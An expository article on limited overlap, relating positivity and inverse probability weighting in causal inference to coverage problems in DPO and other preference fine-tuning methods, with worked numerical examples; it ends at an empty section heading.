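# Limited overlap in causal inference and in off-policy preference learning

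## Overlap, importance weights and preference fine-tuning

Causal inference is the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, such as how patients would fare if all of them took a drug compared with if none did. Overlap, or positivity, is the condition that every kind of patient has a non-zero chance of receiving each treatment. Where overlap is limited, some kinds of patient almost never get one of the treatments, so the records contain little or nothing about how it would work for them.

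A similar problem arises in preference fine-tuning, the stage of training in which people compare pairs of responses and a language model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The comparisons mostly involve responses that an earlier version of the model was likely to write. Training then pushes the model towards other responses, for which there may be hardly any comparisons. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have each developed remedies, many of them closely related. Some remedies estimate the original quantity more accurately. Others replace it with a quantity that is easier to estimate, and readers can easily miss the change.

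### Treatments and overlap

In the potential outcomes framework, each patient has an outcome $Y(1)$ under treatment and an outcome $Y(0)$ without it, and we observe only one of them for each patient. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of $Y(1)-Y(0)$ over the whole population. The ATE is an estimand, or target, which is the quantity an estimation procedure converges to with unlimited data.

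The propensity score $e(x)$ is the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ receives the treatment. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for recovering the ATE from a study without randomisation. The recorded outcome must be the potential outcome for the treatment the patient actually had. The study must have measured every characteristic that influences both treatment and outcome. There must also be overlap, which the tutorial defines as $e(x)$ staying some fixed distance above 0 and below 1.

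Inverse probability weighting then corrects for the fact that doctors choose whom to treat. It counts each patient in proportion to one over the probability of the treatment that patient received. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, write the estimator as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{A_iY_i}{e(X_i)}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{(1-A_i)Y_i}{1-e(X_i)},$$

where $A_i$ is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. They use estimated propensities, because in most medical data nobody knows the true ones.

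In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the same infection. 800 have no record of penicillin allergy, and doctors give penicillin to half of them. The other 200 have an old and doubtful record of a rash, and doctors give penicillin to only 10 of them. So the propensity score $e(x)$ is 0.5 for patients without a record and 0.05 for patients with one.

| | Recover on penicillin | Recover on another antibiotic |
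|---|---|---|
| No allergy record | 320 of 400 | 280 of 400 |
| Doubtful allergy record | 5 of 10 | 114 of 190 |

The raw recovery rates are 79% on penicillin and 67% on the alternative, a difference of about 12 percentage points. Weighting counts each of the 320 recoveries twice and each of the 5 twenty times, which gives 740 recoveries per 1,000 patients on penicillin, or 74%. The same calculation gives 68% for the alternative. The ATE is therefore 6 points, the average of a 10-point gain for the 800 patients and a 10-point loss for the 200.

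Each of the ten patients with a record who took penicillin stands for twenty people. If one more of the ten had recovered, the estimate would have been 8 points instead of 6. One more recovery among the 400 would have moved it by only 0.2. An alternative to weighting is an outcome model, which predicts recovery from the patient's characteristics and treatment. Doubly robust estimators combine the two and are consistent if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. But *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) reports that their variance is still proportional to one over the propensity, so estimates for rare treatments remain imprecise.

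A structural violation of overlap occurs when the chance of a treatment is exactly zero. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke, who are not eligible for clot-dissolving treatment under current guidelines. A practical violation occurs when the chance is positive but so small that the sample contains few or no cases. Zivich and colleagues call these two kinds of violation deterministic and stochastic. Penicillin treatment for patients with a severe penicillin allergy is a borderline case because, as Zivich and colleagues remark, medical mistakes happen and the probability is not strictly zero.

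A structural violation is a failure of identification, because the mean outcome of treated patients is undefined where no such patient can exist, and a larger study would not define it. A practical violation is a failure of estimation. An analyst can't tell which one is present from the sample alone and needs outside knowledge. Zivich and colleagues give a small dataset in which all 15 people in one group took the treatment, and describe two populations it might have come from. In one, nobody in that group could have gone untreated. In the other, each person had a 0.01 chance of going untreated, so a group of 15 would have no untreated people 86% of the time, though Zivich and colleagues call this result bad luck.

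Larger samples fix practical violations when the characteristics take a few discrete values. But when one of them is continuous, such as exact age, no sample, however large, contains both treatments at every value, so analysts have to use a statistical model to fill the gaps. Zivich and colleagues also note that methods that work for structural violations work for practical ones too, but not necessarily the reverse.

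### How preference fine-tuning works

In preference fine-tuning, a policy is a language model, and $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $a$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model already trained on example responses. In the standard account, this policy also generates two responses to each prompt, and a labeller chooses between them.

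The Bradley-Terry model links those choices to a numerical reward $r(x,a)$ that nobody observes directly. It holds that the chance of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward difference of 1 means that labellers choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of reward cannot be determined from comparisons.

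Developers then fit a reward model $\hat r$, normally a neural network, by maximizing the probability of the observed choices. If the network cannot represent the true reward, then even with unlimited data the fit converges to whichever reward it can represent that has the lowest average loss over the pairs as they were sampled and weighted. Sampling the pairs differently generally leads to a different reward.

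Finally, the developers adjust the policy to score well under the reward model without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\hat r(x,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the average log ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy, with strength $\beta$. It is meant to prevent overoptimization, in which the score under the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) call overoptimization "a causal or counterfactual phenomenon", distinct from ordinary overfitting, because when the comparisons leave out some alternatives, we cannot learn from the data what would happen if the policy chose them.

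*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that fits the policy to the comparisons directly, without training a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy, $r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term in $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, and the result is a loss that contains only the policy, the reference policy and the data:

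$$-\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_-\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $a_+$ is the preferred response and $a_-$ the rejected one. The sum includes only responses in the data, so by itself it leaves much of the policy's behaviour on all other responses undetermined. DPO and its variants are widely used, as Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. The usual form of DPO trains on a fixed dataset collected beforehand.

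### Where the two problems match and where they don't

| Causal inference | Preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Patient with characteristics $x$ | Prompt $x$ |
| Population of patients | Distribution of prompts |
| Treatment $a$ | Response $a$ |
| Propensity score $e(x)$ | Reference probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$ |
| Outcome, observed for one treatment | Preference label, observed for one pair |
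| Mean potential outcome under $a$ | Reward $r(x,a)$ |
| Weight $1/e(x)$ | Weight $\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$ |
| Average treatment effect | Gain in expected reward over the reference policy |

Most of this mapping is already used for evaluating models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) treats the prompt as the context, the whole response as the action and the model that wrote the logged responses as the source of the propensities. Extending the mapping to training on preference labels is an inference from the two literatures. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a different mapping, in which the human labeller is the unit and the prompt together with both responses is the treatment. The mapping in the table suits questions about which responses the data contain, while this one suits questions about who is labelling.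 For example, experts may write harder prompts and also prefer more technical answers, which is confounding in the ordinary medical sense.

The table doesn't show that a preference label applies to a pair of responses. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.01 and 0.99. If we sample both responses in each pair independently from the reference policy, 98% of pairs contain the same response twice and carry no information about the reward difference. Out of 10,000 pairs, about 198 are useful.

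Propensities are easier to obtain for language models than in medicine, but they can still be unavailable or inexact. A model can compute the probability of any response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (word pieces), whereas a hospital has to estimate how its doctors prescribe. Often the compared responses came from a model the developers do not have, in which case *Direct Preference Optimization* fits a substitute reference policy to the preferred responses. Even when the developers have the model, responses may come from an out-of-date copy of it, and the software that generates text can assign a token a slightly different probability from the software that trains the model. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) treats both as sources of bias in training.

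Language models compute token probabilities with the softmax function, which turns any finite scores into positive numbers, so structural violations occur only if the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. But a response with probability $10^{-40}$ will not turn up in any dataset, so a practical violation of that size has the same effect as a structural one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that preference data contain a tiny subset of the possible prompts and responses, each often scored by at most one person. A reward model can generalise beyond them only if a limited number of latent features, such as length, tone and correctness, determine the reward. Overlap then has to hold for combinations of features rather than for exact texts. This requirement is much weaker, but it can still fail. If every answer to a work-related prompt is formal, no amount of such data can separate the effect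 of the topic from the effect of the tone.

The last difference is that researchers in a medical study normally name the treatments they will compare before anyone sees an outcome, whereas fine-tuning searches a huge set of policies for the one with the highest estimated value. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) accordingly separates learning the effect of an action from learning which policy to follow. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* emphasises that the search needs accurate estimates for every candidate policy, including those nobody has used. An error that would only widen a confidence interval in a fixed comparison can mislead the search, because the search tends to select policies whose value the data happen to overstate, and the overstatement is likely to be largest where data are scarcest.

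### What the mean squared weight measures

Both fields reweight observations from one distribution so that they stand in for another. The importance weight of an observation is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced the data. For a new policy $\pi$ this is $w(x,a)=\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$, and multiplying by it converts an average over the reference policy's responses into an average over the new policy's:

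$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,r].$$

Setting $r=1$ shows that the weights average exactly 1 under the reference policy. Their variance is therefore the mean squared weight minus 1. This variance is also the usual definition of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies (some authors halve it), so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

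To see how this quantity acts on a sample, suppose that each observed reward carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average $\frac1n\sum w_ir_i$ then has noise variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum w_i^2$, which for large $n$ is close to $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]/n$. An ordinary average of $m$ responses drawn from the new policy itself would have noise variance $\sigma^2/m$. The two are equal when

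$$m=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]},$$

and this $m$ is the effective sample size. Analysts compute it from the weights in hand as $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, prove a matching bound without assuming anything about noise: for any quantity between −1 and 1, and weights rescaled to add up to one, the mean squared error is at most four times the mean squared weight divided by $n$.

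In the medical problem, to estimate mean recovery if everyone took penicillin, we weight each patient who took it by $1/e(x)$ and give the rest zero weight. The mean squared weight is then the population average of $1/e(x)$. For the invented patients, this is $0.8\times2+0.2\times20=5.6$, so 1,000 patients, 410 of whom took penicillin, give an effective sample size of about 179.

In preference learning theory, the same number is called the coverage coefficient. Huang, Zhan and colleagues define it as the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from the new policy, which equals the average of the squared ratio over responses from the reference policy.

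Return to the prompt with two possible responses, and let training raise the rare one from 0.01 to 0.5 while the common one falls from 0.99 to 0.5. The weights are 50 and about 0.505. The mean squared weight is

$$0.01\times50^2+0.99\times0.505^2\approx25.3,$$

and 10,000 observations are worth about 400. Nearly all of that information comes from the 100 or so observations of the rare response. The KL divergence, meanwhile, is $0.5\log50+0.5\log0.505\approx1.6$ nats (units of natural logarithm), which does not look alarming.

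The two figures differ because the mean squared weight equals the arithmetic mean of the weights over responses from the new policy, while the exponential of the KL divergence equals their geometric mean. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric one, so the mean squared weight is at least $e^{\text{KL}}$, an inequality that Agapiou and colleagues also give. Here $e^{1.6}$ is about 5, a fifth of the true value. The KL divergence gives no corresponding upper bound. If a response's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, the KL divergence is only 0.6 nats but the mean squared weight is about 101. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence itself.

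Real responses have hundreds of tokens, and the weight of a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. *VESPO* (2026) states that the variance of this weight grows exponentially with length. Agapiou and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where steps are independent and identical, the mean squared weight for $d$ steps is the one-step value raised to the power $d$. A one-step value of 1.01, barely above the value of 1 for no change, becomes about 145 after 500 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000.

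Strong selection among whole responses similarly reduces the effective sample size. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses weights based on a response's rank in place of this selection, on 3,973 prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It reports that the effective sample size falls from 3,973 at $N=1$ to about 25 at $N=256$. The formula gives a similar value. If scores have no ties, the winner's rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the mean squared weight is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about 128 at $N=256$, and 3,973 divided by 128 is about 31.

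A high effective sample size does not show that overlap is good, although a low one is a reliable warning. With only 50 observations in the two-response case, there is a 60% chance that the rare response never appears. All 50 weights are then identical and the computed effective sample size is 50, yet the data contain no examples of a response that the new policy will give half the time. Landesberg and Narayan found a similar problem with 4,961 prompts and five policies. The raw effective sample size was under 1% for some policies, and only 26% for a clone of the logging model, whose weights should all have been 1. Stabilising the weights raised it above 80%, but the weighted estimates still ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 94% for fresh responses scored by a calibrated automatic judge. They explain this with a lower bound on the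 standard error. The bound depends on how often the logging model produces responses in the region where the new policy concentrates, so adjusting the weights cannot change it.

The effective sample size is only an approximate guide when learning from comparisons rather than weighting scores. Kim and colleagues prove that any learner limited to comparisons from the starting policy has a worst-case error that grows with coverage divided by the number of comparisons. But their measure of coverage compares how widely the target and starting policies spread over the features of responses, and it can be far smaller than the largest weight. If another model generated the responses, that model's coverage matters instead.

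Huang, Zhan and colleagues call a method robust if the amount of data it needs depends on the coverage coefficient of the policy it is trying to match. For methods without that caution, the amount generally grows with the largest coefficient of any policy they might select, and for a language model that coefficient can be extremely large.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define coverage differently, as one over the probability that the current policy gives a best response, averaged over prompts. For the reference policy, this equals the coverage coefficient of an ideal policy that keeps only the best responses in their original proportions. Their quantity changes during training, however, and good overlap at the start does not guarantee good overlap later. They construct a case in which the starting model needs at most six attempts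 on average to give a best response, but basic policy-gradient training drives the probability of that response close to zero while expected reward rises. The KL penalty does not prevent this. The proof uses exact gradients, so the decline is not caused by a lack of data.

### Asking what a remedy changes

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, describe the remedies they review as giving up some closeness to the original target in exchange for identifiability, and they recommend making this trade systematically. For preference fine-tuning, one way to do so is to split the objective into three parts: the prompts it averages over, the policies it allows or penalises, and the reward it uses to score responses. In medicine, these correspond to the patients, the treatments under comparison and the outcome. One can then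 ask of any remedy which part it changes, whether the change vanishes as data grow, and whether whoever applies the remedy declares the change.

Trimming drops observations with extreme propensity scores or weights. In the penicillin data, keeping only patients with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 removes all 200 who have an allergy record, and the estimate becomes 10 points. The estimate now applies to a different group of patients, so even a million more patients would not bring it back to 6. But 10 is correct for people without a record, and it is not misleading to report it as the estimate for that group.

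Truncation, or clipping, keeps every observation and caps the weight. With the threshold again at 0.1, the ten rare patients count ten times each instead of twenty, recovery on penicillin drops from 74% to 69%, and the estimated effect shrinks to 1 point. Liu and colleagues say that truncation preserves the original target but may introduce bias. Under a fixed cap, this bias does not shrink as the sample grows, so the method converges to something other than the ATE, even if the analyst meant to estimate the ATE. The bias can disappear if the cap loosens at a suitable rate as the sample grows. Liu and colleagues cite several methods that do this and add that these methods work only where the overlap violation is not structural.

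The target can also change without anyone applying a remedy. If the logging policy never takes some action that the new policy would take, plain weighting still returns a number, but *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) explains that this number estimates the new policy's value restricted to the actions in the log. No weight is extreme, because the missing actions have no weights.

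Stating assumptions is the weakest point in practice, at least in medicine. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned positivity and 20 reported a check for violations. Studies that used reinforcement learning, the medical work closest in method to policy optimisation, left their causal assumptions unstated more often than studies that used the standard epidemiological methods for time-varying treatments.

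## DPO when the data leave out some responses

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, and its loss contains only the responses in that set. The two-stage method first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy on responses that the policy itself generates. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved that, to reliably find the best policy, DPO needs comparisons that cover much more of the response space than the two-stage method needs, provided that the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits. The best policy here is the one with the highest true reward after subtracting the KL penalty.

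### Two coverage conditions

Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$ and every prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

"Every policy" includes one that always gives the same response, so the reference policy must give each possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about $10^{249}$ sequences of 53 tokens, the longest summary that Song and colleagues allow in their experiments. The least likely of these sequences has a probability of at most $10^{-249}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least $10^{249}$.

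Coverage within a KL ball sets the same kind of limit, $C_\epsilon$, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\epsilon$. A policy that always gives one extremely unlikely response lies outside the ball, so it does not affect $C_\epsilon$. $C_\epsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be far smaller.

Both constants measure how much an error in the learned reward can grow when the policy moves from responses the reference policy often produces to ones it rarely or never produces. Suppose the learned reward has mean squared error $\delta$ on responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO then falls short of the best policy by at most a fixed multiple of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\delta}$, and the two-stage method by at most a fixed multiple of $C_\epsilon\sqrt{\delta}$. They also prove that DPO has no guarantee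 without global coverage.

### Fitting two responses and favouring a third

The proof uses a single prompt with three possible responses, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Let the penalty strength $\beta$ be 1 and the true rewards of the first two responses be $\ln 1.5$ and $\ln 0.5$. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. These add up to 1, so the normalising constant $Z$ is 1.

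When $\beta$ and $Z$ both equal 1, a DPO policy's implied reward for a response $a$ is $\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$. If a policy's implied rewards for the first two responses are both 0.1 too low, the mean squared error is only 0.01, and the policy's probabilities for those responses are the best policy's probabilities multiplied by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Best policy | Policy with error 0.1 |
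|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.75 | 0.679 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.25 | 0.226 |
| Third | 0 | any value | 0 | 0.095 |

The first two probabilities now add up to 0.905, so the third response must have probability 0.095. The reference policy never gives that response, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity, however good the response is.

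The same algebra applies for any rewards and gives the unseen response a share of $1-e^{-\text{error}/\beta}$ of the probability, so a weaker penalty (a smaller $\beta$) makes the problem worse. With $\beta=0.05$, the value in Song and colleagues' experiments, an error of 0.1 would allow 86% of the probability to go to the unseen response.

Song and colleagues deliberately assume more than DPO can achieve. Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, and the flawed policy in the example gets the difference exactly right. It makes the first response three times as likely as the second, as the best policy does, so it correctly predicts that labellers will choose the first 75% of the time. Its DPO loss is therefore the lowest possible, even with unlimited comparisons of these two responses. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.0075, 0.0025 and 0.99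 has the same loss.

Earlier constructions relied on arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward, or on labellers who always make the same choice. Song and colleagues need neither, and they prove a similar result for IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. They trace the common belief that DPO is equivalent to the two-stage method to an assumption that the implied reward is accurate for every response. Models trained by supervised learning are normally accurate only on average, over the kinds of response in the data.

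### Why fresh samples help

The two-stage method computes its KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy it is training. If that policy gave the third response 9.5% of the time, about one sample in ten would have an infinite penalty. DPO computes log ratios only for the responses in its dataset. In the example these are 0.31 and −0.79, and neither indicates a problem.

This protection depends on the reward model. Suppose the reference policy gives the third response with probability 0.001 instead of zero, $\beta$ is 1, and the reward model mistakenly scores this response 12 points above the others. The penalised optimum multiplies the response's odds by $e^{12}$, about 163,000, so it gives that response 99% of the time. If all scores must lie between −1 and 1, the factor is at most $e^2$, and the third response's probability is at most about 0.7%.

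Song and colleagues therefore assume that no score exceeds some $R'$ in absolute value. Their bound on the KL divergence then has a short explanation. The trained policy maximises average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so it must do at least as well as the reference policy, whose KL divergence from itself is zero. Any penalty it pays must be worth no more than its gain in score, and that gain cannot exceed $2R'$. Hence

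$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The assumption that reward scores are bounded is realistic, because developers commonly clip or normalise them during training. DPO's implied reward has no such limit, because it is a log ratio of probabilities. Even when the scores are bounded, the resulting bound on KL divergence is only useful if they are small compared with $\beta$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the bound is 40 nats.

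A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee small weights. Song and colleagues note that when the KL divergence is at most $\epsilon$, the ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ can be as large as $e^{\epsilon/\pi(a)}$. At 1 nat, a response that the new policy gives 10% of the time may have had a reference probability of about 5 in a million, a ratio of roughly 22,000. The true value of $C_\epsilon$ can therefore be very large, which makes the guarantee for the two-stage method weak. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty would not be enough if the data covered only the best policy. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) describes a cautious variant of DPO whose guarantee requires coverage of only the best policy and a baseline.

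### Exact zeros and very small probabilities

The third response in the proof is a structural violation of overlap, whereas language models mostly have practical ones. With the structural violation, the flawed policy's KL divergence is infinite. If the reference probability of the third response is instead one in a million, the divergence is about 1.1 nats, compared with 0.13 for the best policy. At a reference probability of $10^{-40}$, the flawed policy's divergence is about 8.6 nats.

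The flaw remains as long as the third response is missing from the sample. If its reference probability is one in a million, about two in every million pairs of independently sampled responses include it. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons would leave it out about 82% of the time, and DPO's loss would then not distinguish the best policy from the flawed one. More comparisons would eventually fix this, but at a reference probability of $10^{-40}$ the number needed would be impractical.

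Exact zeros also arise when the responses come from a source other than the reference policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse DPO with unlimited comparisons from a separate source. If that source never produces some response, the loss does not constrain the response's probability, even if the reference policy produces it often. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) nevertheless considers it an advantage that DPO does not rely on how the samples were generated, which makes the method attractive when another model wrote them.

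### Whether training reaches the flawed policies

Song and colleagues prove that a bad policy exists among those that fit the data well, but they don't prove that training would produce it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise this objection in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* and say it is unclear whether DPO could output such a policy. The example above partly answers the objection, since the flawed policy minimises the loss exactly. But many other policies minimise it too, and which one training reaches depends on where training starts and how the model represents probabilities.

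Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the comparisons never include it. If so, DPO would not make bad unseen responses more likely, but it would not make good ones more likely either.

A simple calculation suggests that this is only approximately right. Suppose that each response has its own score and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. A DPO step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. The scores of unseen responses don't change, but their probabilities do, because probabilities must sum to 1. If both compared responses start with probabilities near 0.5, moving their scores apart slightly lowers the total probability of all other responses. Plain gradient descent from the reference policy in the three-response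 example would therefore not end at the flawed policy.

Now suppose the preferred response starts with probability 0.09, the rejected one with 0.81 and an unseen one with 0.10. Raising the first score by 1 and lowering the second by 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.16. The unseen response's probability rises by more than half, although it appears in no comparison. If there were several unseen responses, their probabilities would all grow by the same factor, so the most likely one would gain the most. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a similar result, that probability can shift to other non-preferred outputs, particularly those that were likely to begin with. It also plots a training run in which such an output becomes more probable even though preferred responses are rising and rejected ones falling, as intended.

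In a neural network, responses also share parameters, so training on one response changes the probabilities of others. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this with a small recurrent network that chose a sequence of actions, each from three options. They trained it on a single preference between two sequences with each of three related methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. In all three cases, the network put substantial probability on some sequences outside the comparison, while the probability of the compared sequences fell.

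The evidence is less direct for full-sized language models. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses gradually declined during DPO training. The paper interprets this as movement towards responses outside the data, including irrelevant ones, and attributes it to both the form of the loss and the fixed dataset. But these two responses are only a tiny fraction of what a language model can write, so a fall in their probability could mean either that the model now writes nonsense or that it writes better answers in different words.

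Rafailov and colleagues give a reason to expect some decline in the probabilities of preferred responses. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on these responses before DPO, so the responses resemble samples from that policy. The average log ratio of their probabilities under the trained and reference policies is then roughly −KL(reference ‖ trained), whereas the usual penalty uses KL(trained ‖ reference). This average must fall as the trained policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, quality improved at first as the probabilities declined and deteriorated only later.

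Song and colleagues show in simulations that the same drift can be useful. In the first, each of 100 responses had 16 numerical features, and its reward was a weighted sum of them. The comparisons covered only the first 50 responses, and the best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and the two-stage method raised the best response's probability while lowering that of preferred responses in the data, because the comparisons were varied enough to determine the weight of every feature. Song and colleagues then removed the features, so that nothing learned about one response applied to another. With 500 responses, half of them missing from the comparisons, DPO raised the average probability of the missing ones, whose rewards were random.

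DPO can also fail when coverage is good. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three equally likely responses, of which the second is the best and the third is the worst. Their model has one adjustable parameter, which can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second. If most comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO correctly learns that the first is better and raises its probability, which lowers that of the best response. Expected reward then falls below that of the reference policy, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. This happens because the model is too rigid to represent the true reward and the choice of pairs is unbalanced.

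### Adding a KL term to DPO

Song and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps most of DPO's simplicity. Hybrid Preference Optimization, or HyPO, minimises

$$\text{DPO loss}+\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and estimates the second term on new responses from the current policy. At each step the model writes some responses, the algorithm compares their probabilities under the current and reference policies, and the update discourages those whose probability has grown most. Nobody labels these responses, and there is no reward model to train.

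In the three-response example, any positive $\lambda$ rules out the flawed policy because the penalty is then infinite. If the reference probability were tiny instead of zero, the penalty would be finite and the result would depend on the size of $\lambda$.

The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, and two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries on 600 validation examples, and a reward model trained on the same task also scored them. The figures are averages over three runs.

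| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

The reduction in KL divergence is large compared with the variation between runs. The improvement in win rate is clear for the larger model but less so for the smaller one, where the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points for each method. At 2.8 billion parameters, the difference in reward-model score is within the variation between runs. HyPO took four to five hours to train, compared with one to two for DPO. Its win rates were also lower than those published for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in the two-stage method. Song and colleagues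 suggest that their theory may not capture everything that makes the two-stage method work, and that a separately learned reward may generalise better.

They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, which took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of chat responses, the length-adjusted win rate was 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, whereas HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. These runs are harder to interpret because HyPO also penalized long responses.

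A KL divergence of 49 nats is still very large. The mean squared weight is at least $e^{\text{KL}}$, which here is about $2\times10^{21}$, so weighting the reference policy's responses could not give a usable estimate of the new policy's quality. HyPO brings the new policy closer to the reference policy but does not restore overlap in the ordinary statistical sense.

Whether HyPO changes the target depends on the version. Song and colleagues first derive it as DPO with an upper limit of $2R'/\beta$ on the KL divergence. If the best policy's true rewards lie within $R'$, it already satisfies this limit, so the limit excludes bad policies without moving the optimum. In practice they do not know $R'$ and choose a fixed $\lambda$ instead. This adds a second penalty to the one already in DPO's loss, which keeps the fitted policy closer to the reference policy than the optimum of the original objective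 is. In the three-response example with $\lambda=0.1$, the first response would get 73% instead of the correct 75%, and more comparisons would not change this. With $\lambda=0.0001$, the value used in the TL;DR runs, the shift in this example would be negligible.

The new samples also contain no information about preferences, so they can show that the policy has changed but not whether its new responses are good. The lower bound that Kim and colleagues prove for learners whose only comparisons come from the starting policy therefore applies to HyPO and the two-stage method as well as DPO. In their analysis, labelling new responses in each round greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed for high precision, though the first round still needs enough comparisons to make up for poor initial coverage.

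### Overoptimization without a reward model

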